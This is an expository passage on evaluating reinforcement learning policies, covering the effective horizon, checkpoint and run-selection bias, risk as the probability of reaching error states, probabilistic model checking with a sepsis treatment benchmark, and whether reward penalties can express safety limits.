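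Longer runs tend to be harder. PPO and DQN both solved the first 20 steps of Pong, but over 100 steps both fell several points short of the optimum. Full games last much longer, and their optimal returns remain unknown.

### The effective horizon

DQN and PPO explore largely at random, which in theory can take far too long to find a reward. With three possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences of actions. If only one of them earned a reward, an agent might have to try most of them.

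Laidlaw and colleagues found that in 104 of BRIDGE's 155 deterministic environments, an agent acts optimally if it always takes the action with the highest value under the random policy, which takes every action with equal probability. This helps to explain why random exploration is so often enough. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51.

Greedy choices based on the random policy's values can also be wrong. Suppose the robot's yard had a second junction, where one turn leads to a delivery worth 10 and the other to a collision worth 0. A robot that turns at random averages 5 in the yard, so the corridor looks better at 9.7. One sweep of value iteration replaces the random turn with the best one and raises the yard's value to 10. The team calls an environment solvable at depth $k$ if $k - 1$ such sweeps, followed by greedy choices, give an optimal policy. The original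 depot has depth 1, and the version with the second junction has depth 2.

The depth alone doesn't determine how hard a task is, because the agent must also estimate the values accurately enough to choose correctly. The team studied this with a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At the first step, GORP tries every sequence of $k$ actions, finishes each run with random actions, and repeats this $m$ times per sequence. It adopts the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, then moves on to the second step. With $A$ actions and $T$ steps, this takes about

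$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

steps of experience. The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. In the worst case, the required experience grows exponentially with the full length $T$. For GORP, it grows exponentially only with $H$, which may be much smaller.

In a simple example, a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. After the correct first action, random play completes the sequence with a probability of 1 in 512, and after the wrong one it never does. The greedy choice would be correct, but the agent needs hundreds of runs to see any difference between the two actions, so the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If instead every correct action earns 1 until the first mistake, the correct first action is worth almost 2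 under random play and the wrong one is worth 0, and a few runs are enough to tell them apart. Giving all these rewards at the end of the run would make no difference, since the random runs continue to the end.

For the first 50 steps of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives an upper limit of 2,500 × 3^10.2, or about 180 million, steps of experience, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the limit is still more than 100 times too high, but far closer than the worst-case figure. Across BRIDGE, a cut-off based on the effective horizon correctly classified 86% of environments by whether PPO would solve them, compared with 63% for one based on the worst-case formula.

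Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the effective horizon requires the complete table of states. This makes the measure more useful for explaining results than for predicting whether PPO will succeed in a new environment. The measure also leaves out generalisation, a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

#### SQIRL and environments with chance

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, so it fails when the same action can lead to different states. It solved only 26 of the 155 environments with repeated actions. SQIRL, short for shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning, adapts the idea by using a neural network to estimate values across many states. For each step of the task, it follows the choices it has learned for earlier steps, then acts at random. It fits a network to the resulting returns, applies up to four sweeps of value iteration,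 and fixes the greedy choice for that step.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that SQIRL finds an ε-optimal policy with high probability if the environment is solvable at a small depth and the network predicts accurately on data like its training data. The second condition is weaker than the greedy bound's requirement of accuracy in every state. SQIRL also makes only a few sweeps, which limits how much bootstrapped errors can build up.

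In more than half of the environments with repeated actions, greedy choices based on the random policy's exact values reach at least 95% of the optimal return. This percentage is measured from the lowest possible return, so in a task with returns between −10 and 10 the threshold would be 9. The missing 5% can matter a lot in practice. If a delivery is worth 10, a collision is worth 0 and the best policy never collides, a policy that collides in 5% of its runs still meets the threshold.

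SQIRL solved 69 environments. It succeeded in 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none where both failed. The amount of experience it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount PPO needed, compared with 0.48 between DQN and PPO. This is good evidence that the same tasks are easy for all three algorithms. It doesn't establish that PPO and DQN succeed by the same mechanism as SQIRL, and they solve some environments that SQIRL doesn't. The comparison also favored SQIRL, because the researchers searched for its best settings in each environment and tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning rather than a practical replacement for it.

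### Which run and which checkpoint

Training the same algorithm twice on the same task can produce policies of very different quality, because the network starts from random parameters and the agent explores at random. The BRIDGE results with repeated actions use the median of five training runs, so an environment counts as solved if at least three runs reached the optimum, even if the other two failed. The chance of a bad training run, δ in the earlier guarantees, could therefore be large even in a solved environment.

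How good an algorithm appears depends heavily on how its training runs are summarized. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a good policy, the best of five runs has a 67% chance of being good, while the median run has only a 6% chance. Reporting the best run shows what the algorithm can achieve, but someone who trains it once will probably get a worse policy.

Researchers must also choose which policy from each run to report, because performance often falls after it has risen, and sometimes collapses. They usually report either the last policy or the best of several checkpoints, which are copies saved and tested at intervals. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested both practices on standard robot-control benchmarks, using one well-established algorithm that learns both a policy and a value function. They found that both can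 miss the best policy of the run by a considerable margin. A poor choice of checkpoint can therefore make an algorithm look further from the optimum than its best policy was.

Picking the best test result can also cause the opposite error. The Breakout result in the table, 2.84, is above the optimal expected return of 2.69. Each run included up to 500 tests, and the table reports the highest average, which luck pushes up. For the yard policy, a test of 100 trips has a 13% probability of no collisions, which gives an average of 10, above the true 9.8. Over ten such tests, the probability of at least one without collisions is 76%. Slightly suboptimal policies can pass the test for "solved" in the same way.

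Testing the chosen policy again on new runs removes this bias. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend choosing the policy by separate validation tests and limiting the computing time these tests may use. Without such tests, researchers often estimate performance from the training data. Echevarrieta and colleagues cite earlier work that found these estimates too optimistic.

### Better than people, best known and near-optimal

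When the optimum is unknown, a common substitute is human performance. Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with a professional games tester. As Google Research explains, they calculated a score for each game as

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}.$$

A score of 150% means that DQN beat random play by one and a half times as much as the tester did. This percentage does not depend on the best possible result. If random play earns 0 points, the tester 100 and DQN 150, the score is 150% whether a perfect player would earn 160 points or 1,600.

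Another substitute for the optimum is the best known result, but how close it comes to the optimum varies between tasks. In the first 100 steps of Pong with repeated actions, the best known result was DQN's average of −4.18, ahead of PPO and SQIRL. Without the exact calculation, this might have passed for a good result, but the optimum is −1.41. DQN also had the best average of the three in the first 100 steps of Freeway, where its 11.47 was about 3% below the optimum of 11.83.

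A near-optimal policy need not be better than people. In the first 20 steps of Freeway, DQN reached the optimum of 2, but a careful human player might equal it.

People have also beaten superhuman Go programs by steering games into unusual positions, which have little weight in such averages.

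## Risk as a property of a policy in its environment

A full description of the environment contains enough information to calculate how often a policy ends in harm.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once we fix a policy, it makes that choice in every state and only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give its transition probabilities for a policy that may choose at random:

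$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

For a deterministic policy, the sum has only one term. For the delivery robot that tosses a coin at the depot, the formula gives the same 1% chance of a collision as before.

The robot's runs end after one action, so its table of outcomes already contains the answer. In longer tasks, the probability of ever reaching a certain state comes from a set of equations. Suppose the yard has a gate that is often closed. Each attempt to cross the yard now ends in a collision with a probability of 2%, in a delivery with 49%, and at the closed gate with 49%, which sends the robot back to the depot. If the robot always chooses the yard, its probability ρ (rho) of ever colliding satisfies

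$$\rho = 0.02 + 0.49\,\rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = 0.02/0.51 \approx 3.9\%.$$

Each attempt is as dangerous as before, but the robot makes about two attempts per run, which nearly doubles the probability of a collision. In a larger chain, each state has one such equation, in which the probability of reaching a collision from that state equals the average of this probability over the next states.

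### Error states and the definition of risk

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, turn this probability into a definition of risk. They mark some states as error states, which are dangerous or undesirable to enter, and end the run when it reaches one. The risk of a policy π from a starting state $s$ is the probability that the run ever gets there:

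$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\big(s_i \in \Phi \text{ for some step } i \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big)$$

Here Φ (phi) is the set of error states. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return corresponds to the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the return when human lives are at stake.

Under this definition, a policy's risk does not depend on rewards. If the customer paid 1,000 for a delivery instead of 10, the policy that always takes the yard would have the same risk, although training might then produce a different policy.

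The risk depends on the environment. In a yard where 5% of trips end in a collision, the same policy has a risk of 5%. The risk also depends on where the run starts and on which states count as errors, and the choice of error states cannot be derived mathematically. With the gate in place, the risk from the depot is 3.9% if only collisions count, but 51% if the operators also count arriving at a closed gate as a failure.

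#### Why risk is an expected cost

Geibel and Wysotzki show that the probability of ending in an error state is a value function for a cost separate from the reward. They add one state, which the agent enters after each run ends. Moving there from an error state has a cost of 1, and every other move has a cost of 0.

A run that reaches an error state therefore has a total cost of exactly 1, and any other run has a total cost of 0. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The expected total cost is therefore the risk:

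$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} c_i \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

where $c_i$ is the cost at step $i$. The cost falls due on leaving the error state rather than on entering it, so that a run which starts in an error state also has a risk of 1.

This result means that methods for estimating returns can also estimate risk. For example, a variant of Q-learning can search for the policy with the lowest risk. If some runs never end, the equations for the risk may have several solutions. The smallest non-negative solution is the correct one, so a robot that circles the depot forever has a risk of 0.

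The sum has no discount factor. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a collision sure to happen 100 steps ahead would add only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, to the total. Geibel and Wysotzki also consider a discounted version because it makes their learning algorithm more stable, but they note that it underestimates the actual risk.

### The feed-tank experiment

Geibel and Wysotzki tested their approach on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. Liquid enters the tank at a rate that varies at random, and the agent chooses the outflow at each of 16 steps. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and the run reaches an error state if the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

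A policy that always chooses 0.8 earns a return of 0 in every run, which is the best possible. However, the inflow is high at first, and with average inflows this policy would raise the level to 0.74 after four steps. Given the random variation that the paper specifies, the probability that the level is then above 0.75 is about 30%, so a policy that is optimal by the reward has a risk of at least about 30%.

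To find safer policies, the algorithm learns one value function for the reward and another for the 0/1 cost, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. It starts by considering only the risk, then gradually increases the weight on the reward as long as the risk stays below the user's limit. The total squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.0076 with a limit of 20% and 0.02 with a limit of 10%, so halving the permitted risk made the outflow less steady.

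An earlier analytical method by Li and colleagues reached 0.0123 at the 20% limit and 0.0484 at the 10% limit. The learned policies had an advantage in this comparison because they could react to the current tank level, whereas the analytical method fixed all 16 outflows in advance. When Geibel and Wysotzki also fixed the outflows in advance, they did better than the analytical method at the 20% limit (0.0104) but worse at the 10% limit (0.0622).

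When only the tank level had to be controlled, the lowest risk of the learned policies was about 0. In a harder version, where the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, the lowest risk was 6.2%. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that a policy with more information, such as the inflow rates, could lower this risk.

### Variance, worst case and CVaR

Much of the earlier research on risk in reinforcement learning was about the spread of the returns instead. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) defines several measures of this spread, which we can apply to the original yard, without the gate.

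The variance is the average squared distance from the expected return. For the yard, it is 0.98 × 0.2² + 0.02 × 9.8² = 1.96. The worst case is the lowest return that can occur, which is 0 here.

Value at risk is the return at a chosen percentile of the distribution. At the 5th percentile, the yard's return is 10, because only 2% of runs end in a collision. The yard therefore looks better than the corridor by this measure, which does not reflect the collisions. At the 1st percentile, the yard's return is 0.

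Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over a chosen percentage of runs, taken from the worst. The worst 5% of yard runs consist of the 2% that end in a collision and another 3% that end in a delivery, so their mean return is (2 × 0 + 3 × 10)/5 = 6. The worst 1% all end in a collision, so their mean return is 0.

These measures can overstate or understate the risk. The table adds three invented policies to the two familiar ones. The first drives into a wall on every run. The second takes a safe route to customers, half of whom pay 5 and half 15. The third collects its 10 for a delivery, then collides on the way out in 2% of runs.

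| Policy | Expected return | Variance | Mean of worst 5% | Mean of worst 1% | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 9.8 | 1.96 | 6 | 0 | 2% |
| Corridor | 9.7 | 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Always collides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Safe route, uneven pay | 10 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Collides after delivery | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2% |

The policy that always collides has zero variance, since every run has the same return. It can still be identified using CVaR, because its returns are low. But when the robot collides after delivery, every run returns 10, so no measure based on returns can distinguish this policy from a safe one.

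The feed tank is another example. Geibel and Wysotzki applied Neuneier and Mihatsch's risk-sensitive learning method to it, which has a setting that ranges from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Changing this setting made little difference. The method found the policy that always chooses 0.8, whose best and worst returns are both 0, so even a very risk-averse agent has no reason to avoid it. In a separate test on a small grid, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal.

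Farhi proposes maximising the probability that the return reaches a threshold. The yard succeeds in 98% of runs whether the threshold is 9 or 9.9, while the corridor succeeds in every run at 9 and in none at 9.9. The probability of missing the threshold equals the risk only when the runs that miss it are exactly those that reach an error state.

CVaR has an advantage over the probability of error because it takes severity into account. A policy that scratches a wall in 2% of runs and one that injures a person in 2% of runs have the same probability of error if both outcomes count as error states. Evaluators can distinguish between them by defining several sets of error states and calculating the probability of error for each.

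### How risk accumulates

The 2% risk is for a single trip. If the robot makes 100 independent trips through the yard, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, while the average return per trip is still 9.8. To keep the probability of any collision in 100 trips below 5%, the risk per trip would have to be at most about 1 in 2,000.

This calculation depends on the trips being independent. Suppose instead that the forklift from the earlier example works in the yard all day on one day in ten, and that the robot collides on 20% of its trips on those days and never on other days. A robot that makes 100 trips a day would then have at least one collision on only about 10% of days, but would average 20 collisions on each of those days. The average risk per trip would still be 2%.

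Risk also accumulates within a run. If each step has a 0.01% chance of failure, a run of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of failure. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety because errors compound over a long run.

A risk estimate for a task without a natural end needs a time limit, because over unlimited time any constant chance of failure, however small, eventually leads to a failure. Gross and Spieker studied a game in which an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid and the run ends only when it hits one. They calculated that their trained policy had an 84% probability of a collision within 100 steps.

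### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking automates these calculations. The user describes the environment as an MDP in a formal language and specifies a property, such as eventually reaching an error state, or reaching the goal without first passing through some other state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of not reaching an unsafe position within 30 steps. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the property holds, solving the equations with adaptations of value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming.

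Without a policy, the model checker can calculate the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a deterministic policy without memory can achieve each extreme for the properties it considers.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects reinforcement learning to a model checker called Storm to analyse trained neural networks. The tool begins at the starting state and gets the network's action there. It adds every state that action can lead to, with the probabilities, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. Storm then analyses the finished chain. The tool uses only the network's choice in each state, so the network can have any number of layers.

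In Frozen Lake, a small game, the agent has to cross slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The full environment had 17 states and 152 transitions, while the Markov chain under a trained policy had 14 states and 34 transitions. The model checker Storm calculated an 18% probability that the agent would fall into the water under this policy. The agent could fall in at only one position on the board, which an average score would not reveal.

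#### The same network with and without random choices

After training with PPO, an agent can either draw actions at random from the network's probabilities or always take the most likely one. These two policies can have different risks. In a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker found that the player never hit a falling object when it always took the most likely action, but hit one with probability 1 when it drew actions at random. The game had no time limit in this calculation, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step could add up to certainty. In the dodging game and in a version of Freeway, the two policies had the same results to the precision reported.

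### A sepsis benchmark

ICU-Sepsis is a larger example, which Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients, following the approach of a 2018 clinical study. It models the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The environment has 716 states, nearly all of which group similar patient conditions. Every four hours, the agent chooses one of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluids with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

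In ICU-Sepsis, the undiscounted return of a run is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, so the expected return is the probability of survival. If death is the only error state, the risk is 1 minus the expected return. Unusually, the policy with the highest return then also has the lowest risk.

Choudhary and colleagues tested five common algorithms, with 1,000 training runs each. They stored values and policies in tables and used no neural networks.

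| Policy | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0.78 |
| Estimated policy of the doctors | 0.78 |
| Sarsa | 0.79 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.83 |
| Q-learning | 0.84 |
| DQN | 0.86 |
| PPO | 0.86 |
| Computed optimum | 0.88 |

The algorithms needed between about 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients to converge. DQN and PPO came within about 0.02 of the optimum, which is near-optimal by most standards. In this environment, that difference means one or two more deaths per 100 simulated patients.

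#### What the model checker found

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies model checking to the benchmark. In this model, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751 over all possible policies, so even the best policy has a risk of death of about 12.5%.

The lowest possible risk is quite different for other choices of error state. Gross marked the states in the top quarter of a standard organ failure score as error states. No policy can keep the probability of reaching one below 44%, and the highest achievable probability of surviving without entering one is 47%.

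Gross then trained a neural network policy in two stages. In the first, the network learned to copy the optimal policy that the model checker had computed. In the second, it trained with PPO on 25,000 simulated patients, and whenever it chose a treatment that was not optimal, a shield replaced it with a randomly chosen optimal one. A check of every state the resulting policy can reach confirmed that its survival probability is 0.8751, the highest the model allows. Because both stages relied on the computed solution, this result does not show that reinforcement learning would find an optimal policy by itself.

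The same policy relied heavily on the previous fluid dose, a concern that the survival figure does not reveal. The network receives 47 measurements for each state, including age, blood pressure and the total fluid dose over the previous four hours. Gross shuffled the values of one measurement at a time across the states and recorded how much the network's choices changed. Shuffling the previous fluid dose had the largest effect in 93.4% of states. Disconnecting this input from the network also lowered the survival probability more than disconnecting any other.

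Gross suspects that the policy has learned a simple rule of continuing or adjusting the previous dose, with little regard for the patient's condition. This would not be a mistake within the benchmark, where the previous dose may be a convenient way to tell the states apart. But the same rule could fail with patients for whom dose and condition are related differently. The calculated risk of 12.5% does not account for this possible failure because it applies only to the modeled environment.

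Choudhary and colleagues say that the benchmark should not guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning.

### Limits of the calculation

#### The model has to be correct

The computed probabilities are exact for the model, which may differ from the real environment. Choudhary and colleagues allowed a treatment in a given state only if doctors had used it there at least 20 times. If an agent picks any other treatment, the model substitutes a random choice among the allowed ones. Because the model leaves out treatments that doctors rarely or never used, the lower limit of 0.633 doesn't measure how badly a policy could treat real patients.

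When they reduced the requirement from 20 uses to 5, the optimal policy's survival probability rose from 0.88 to 0.96, although only 77% of the patients in the records had survived. They suspect that the policy exploited rare treatments that had gone well by chance. For example, if a treatment's true survival rate is 80%, there is a 33% chance that five patients in a row will all survive, but only about a 1% chance that 20 will. A planner that searches for the highest value will tend to pick such lucky cases. A model checker would then report a 4% risk of death without making any arithmetic error.

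#### The policy must not have a memory

The induced chain also requires the policy to choose its action from the current state alone. A robot that tries the yard once and switches to the corridor after finding the gate closed has a risk of 2%, compared with 3.9% if it keeps trying. To analyse the switching policy, the modeller has to split the depot state as in the rain example, this time into a first visit and a return from the gate. Treatment history matters in medicine too. Choudhary and colleagues point out that vasopressor doses should change gradually, and a policy based only on the current state may change them abruptly.

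#### The number of states grows quickly

The number of states limits model checking more than the size of the neural network does. In the dodging game on a 10 × 10 grid, the agent and each of the two obstacles can be in 100 places, which gives 100³, or a million, combinations. Gross and colleagues found that the full environment, with 119 million transitions, exceeded the memory of a laptop with 8 GB. The chain induced by a trained policy had 29 million transitions and took just under an hour to analyse. On a 12 × 12 grid, analysing the chain failed as well.

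Building only the chain under the policy does not always reduce the number of states. In the sepsis study, all 717 states (the original 716 and an added starting state) remained reachable, although the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. The reduction is smaller for policies that choose at random, because the chain must include every action they might take. On a smaller grid for the dodging game, Gross and Spieker's chain had 625 states when the agent always took its most likely action and 15,625 when it drew actions at random.

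A continuous quantity, such as the level of the feed tank, has infinitely many values, so the modeller must divide it into a finite number of steps before using these tools. Finer steps describe the tank more accurately but add states. A third obstacle on the 10 × 10 grid would raise the number of combinations to 100 million, and for systems of that size, evaluators usually have to estimate the risk from sampled runs.

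## Whether the reward can account for risk

Up to this point, risk has been something that evaluators calculate separately from the reward. One could object that this is unnecessary if the reward already includes the harm. The argument has three premises:

1. Designers can give every harm a number, a penalty that states how bad it is compared with everything else in the reward.
2. Training comes close to maximising the expected return, penalties included.
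3. Harms occur in training as often as they should, so the penalties carry the right weight.

A near-optimal policy would then already take the right amount of risk, because it would choose a dangerous route only when the benefit outweighed the harm multiplied by its probability. The sepsis benchmark comes close to this ideal, because its return depends only on whether the patient survives.

### Putting a number on harm

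The claim that every harm can have a number is part of the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals satisfy it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A trip through the delivery robot's yard, for example, is a lottery with a 98% chance of a delivery and a 2% chance of a collision. Under their assumptions, the hypothesis holds exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

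- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
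- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. They guarantee that each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$ whose average ranks the lotteries. The fifth lets us divide this utility into rewards for single steps:

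$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. This is the usual formula for the return, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step.

#### Prohibitions and limits

Continuity rules out absolute prohibitions. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of $c$, making the total reward $-c$ instead of 0. The yard and the corridor are then equally good when the probability of a collision is 0.3/(10 + $c$), which is 1.5% for $c$ = 10 and about 0.27% for $c$ = 100. No finite penalty can express the preference of a designer who would not accept any chance of injuring someone in return for a faster delivery. One reply is that no real route is perfectly safe, so anyone who sends out a robot has already accepted a trade of this kind.

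This reply assumes that speed and injury can be weighed on one scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode only goals under which all outcomes are comparable and commensurable. Under completeness, a designer can be indifferent between two outcomes but must have some view of how they compare.

Many safety rules limit harm without specifying how much return would make up for it, and this can violate independence. Suppose an operator wants the highest task return with a risk of at most 1%. The yard has a risk of 2%, so the operator prefers the corridor. Mixing each option equally with the corridor turns the yard into a coin toss between the two routes, with an expected return of 9.75 and a risk of 1%, and leaves the corridor at 9.7. Both now meet the limit, so the operator prefers the option that includes the yard. Bowling and colleagues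 give a similar example and another that violates continuity. An operator who has to obey a 1% rule has this goal even if one could call such preferences irrational.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a goal combines several rewards, a single Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) can rank all policies correctly only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. Maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold is not equivalent to such a sum, except in special cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

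In the depot, for example, a policy that takes the yard with probability $q$ has an expected total of 9.7 + $q$(0.1 − 0.02$c$). This total rises with $q$ if $c$ is below 5, falls if $c$ is above 5, and stays constant if $c$ is 5. Under a 1% limit, the ranking should rise until $q$ = 0.5 and then drop, but no value of $c$ produces that ranking.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a reward can easily pick out any deterministic policy without memory as the best, by giving +1 for the action that the policy would take and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know the policy, and the best policy under the 1% limit is not deterministic. Skalse and Abate also argue that the order in which the reward ranks the other policies matters, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one.

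#### Goals that need memory

The only reason a reward cannot express some goals is that the state omits information they depend on. Suppose the robot passes two junctions and may keep left at both or right at both, but must not switch. If both policies are optimal, then left and right are each optimal at each junction, so switching must be optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain goals of this kind, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid. Adding the robot's first choice to the state allows a reward to express the goal.

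Risk aversion about returns can require the same remedy. An agent might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11. Skalse and Abate proved that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn the return into any of the standard risk-averse utilities for all possible sequences of states and actions. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. It can guarantee a total of 1 by choosing the amount it didn't receive, but only if it remembers the first amount.

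The probability of reaching an error state avoids this difficulty because it is the expected sum of a signal that is 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. A penalty for entering error states is therefore an ordinary Markov reward, and the remaining problem is choosing its size.

Abel and colleagues developed an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either constructs a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or reports that none exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they moved in a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. With the constructed reward, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies, whereas the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different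 ones.

The algorithm needs the environment's transition probabilities, so its users must already know how dangerous each action is. Abel and colleagues also proved that even if a goal can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

Geibel and Wysotzki object that even a well-chosen penalty leaves the resulting probability of harm unknown. With $c$ = 10, the yard's expected total is 9.8 − 0.2 = 9.6. A slow route that never fails and has a reward of 9.6 would have the same total. Evaluators can distinguish the two by counting collisions, but this is a risk assessment separate from the reward.

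### How much risk a near-optimal policy can carry

Although the total does not determine the risk, it does limit it. Let $T$ be the expected task return of a policy, which leaves out the penalty, and let ρ be its risk. If a run pays the penalty at most once and without discounting, the expected total is

$$J = T - c\rho.$$

Let $J^*$ be the highest total that any policy can achieve. An ε-optimal policy has a total of at least $J^* - \varepsilon$, so $T - c\rho \ge J^* - \varepsilon$. Its task return cannot exceed $T_{\max}$, the highest task return of any policy. Replacing $T$ by $T_{\max}$ and solving for ρ gives

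$$\rho \le \frac{T_{\max} - J^* + \varepsilon}{c}.$$

For the robot with $c$ = 10, the corridor is optimal, so $J^*$ = 9.7, while $T_{\max}$ is the yard's 9.8. With ε = 0.1, the bound on risk is (9.8 − 9.7 + 0.1)/10 = 2%. The yard policy has exactly this risk, and its total of 9.6 is just high enough to be ε-optimal. Training could therefore meet its guarantee and still produce a robot that collides on one trip in fifty.

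The table shows how the bound changes with the penalty.

| Penalty $c$ | Yard's total | Corridor's total | Highest risk allowed by the bound (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.78 | 9.7 | 12% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 100 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 0.2% |
| 200,000 | −3,990.2 | 9.7 | 1 in a million |

To guarantee a risk of at most one in a million, the penalty $c$ must be 200,000, and the learner must still stay within 0.1 of the optimum. The rewards range from −10 to 10 when $c$ = 10, but this range becomes about 10,000 times as wide when $c$ = 200,000. For the same error, the number of samples in the worst-case formula grows with the square of the range, so it becomes about 10⁸ times as large.

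A particular task may need far fewer. With $c$ = 10 and a 2% chance of a collision, it takes about 800 trips to estimate the yard's total with a standard error of 0.1. With $c$ = 200,000 and a collision probability of one in a million, it takes about 4 million trips, roughly 5,000 times as many, and the robot would collide about four times in those trips.

The bound also requires a value for ε, which is rarely known for a trained neural network.

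### When a finite penalty is enough

The bound never reaches zero for a finite penalty, but for policies that are exactly optimal there is a stronger result. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that under certain conditions there is a finite threshold above which any penalty makes every optimal policy safe. These policies also earn the highest task return that a safe policy can achieve, so raising the penalty further does no harm. The conditions are:

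- The environment is deterministic.
- Runs start in states from which the agent can avoid failure forever.
- Once failure has become unavoidable, it occurs within a fixed number of steps, $N$.
- The rewards are bounded.

The proof compares states from which failure is avoidable with states from which it is not. A robot that has driven off a ledge has not yet hit the ground, but no action can save it. Since it fails within $N$ steps, discounting shrinks the penalty at most to $\gamma^N c$. A large enough $c$ therefore makes every such state worse than every safe one, and an optimal policy never enters it. Leaving out a term for the last safe step, the condition is

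$$c > \frac{M - W}{\gamma^{N}},$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on what the agent can earn on its way to failure, and $W$ is the lowest value of a safe state when the agent acts optimally but safely.

The threshold grows exponentially with the delay before failure. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. Its badly designed reward is negative while it drives and positive while it falls. With their settings, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 for a fall that lasts one unit of time and about 295 for one that lasts five.

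The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In their simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough when the satellite was rewarded only for reaching the right orbit. When it instead earned 1 per step for being at about the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111.

#### Chance and permitted risk

The yard is not deterministic, and the threshold rises sharply when collisions are rare. If a trip ends in a collision with probability $p$, the corridor is better only when $c$ exceeds 0.3/$p$ − 10. The threshold is 5 for the original 2%, 290 for 0.1% and about 300,000 for one in a million. A finite penalty still works in each case, but to set it the designer has to know how small $p$ might be.

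Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random environments in which some policy can avoid failure with certainty. If every policy has some chance of failing, as in the sepsis benchmark, they recommend considering a limit on risk. They expect that penalties would make the optimal policies worse at the original task in such environments.

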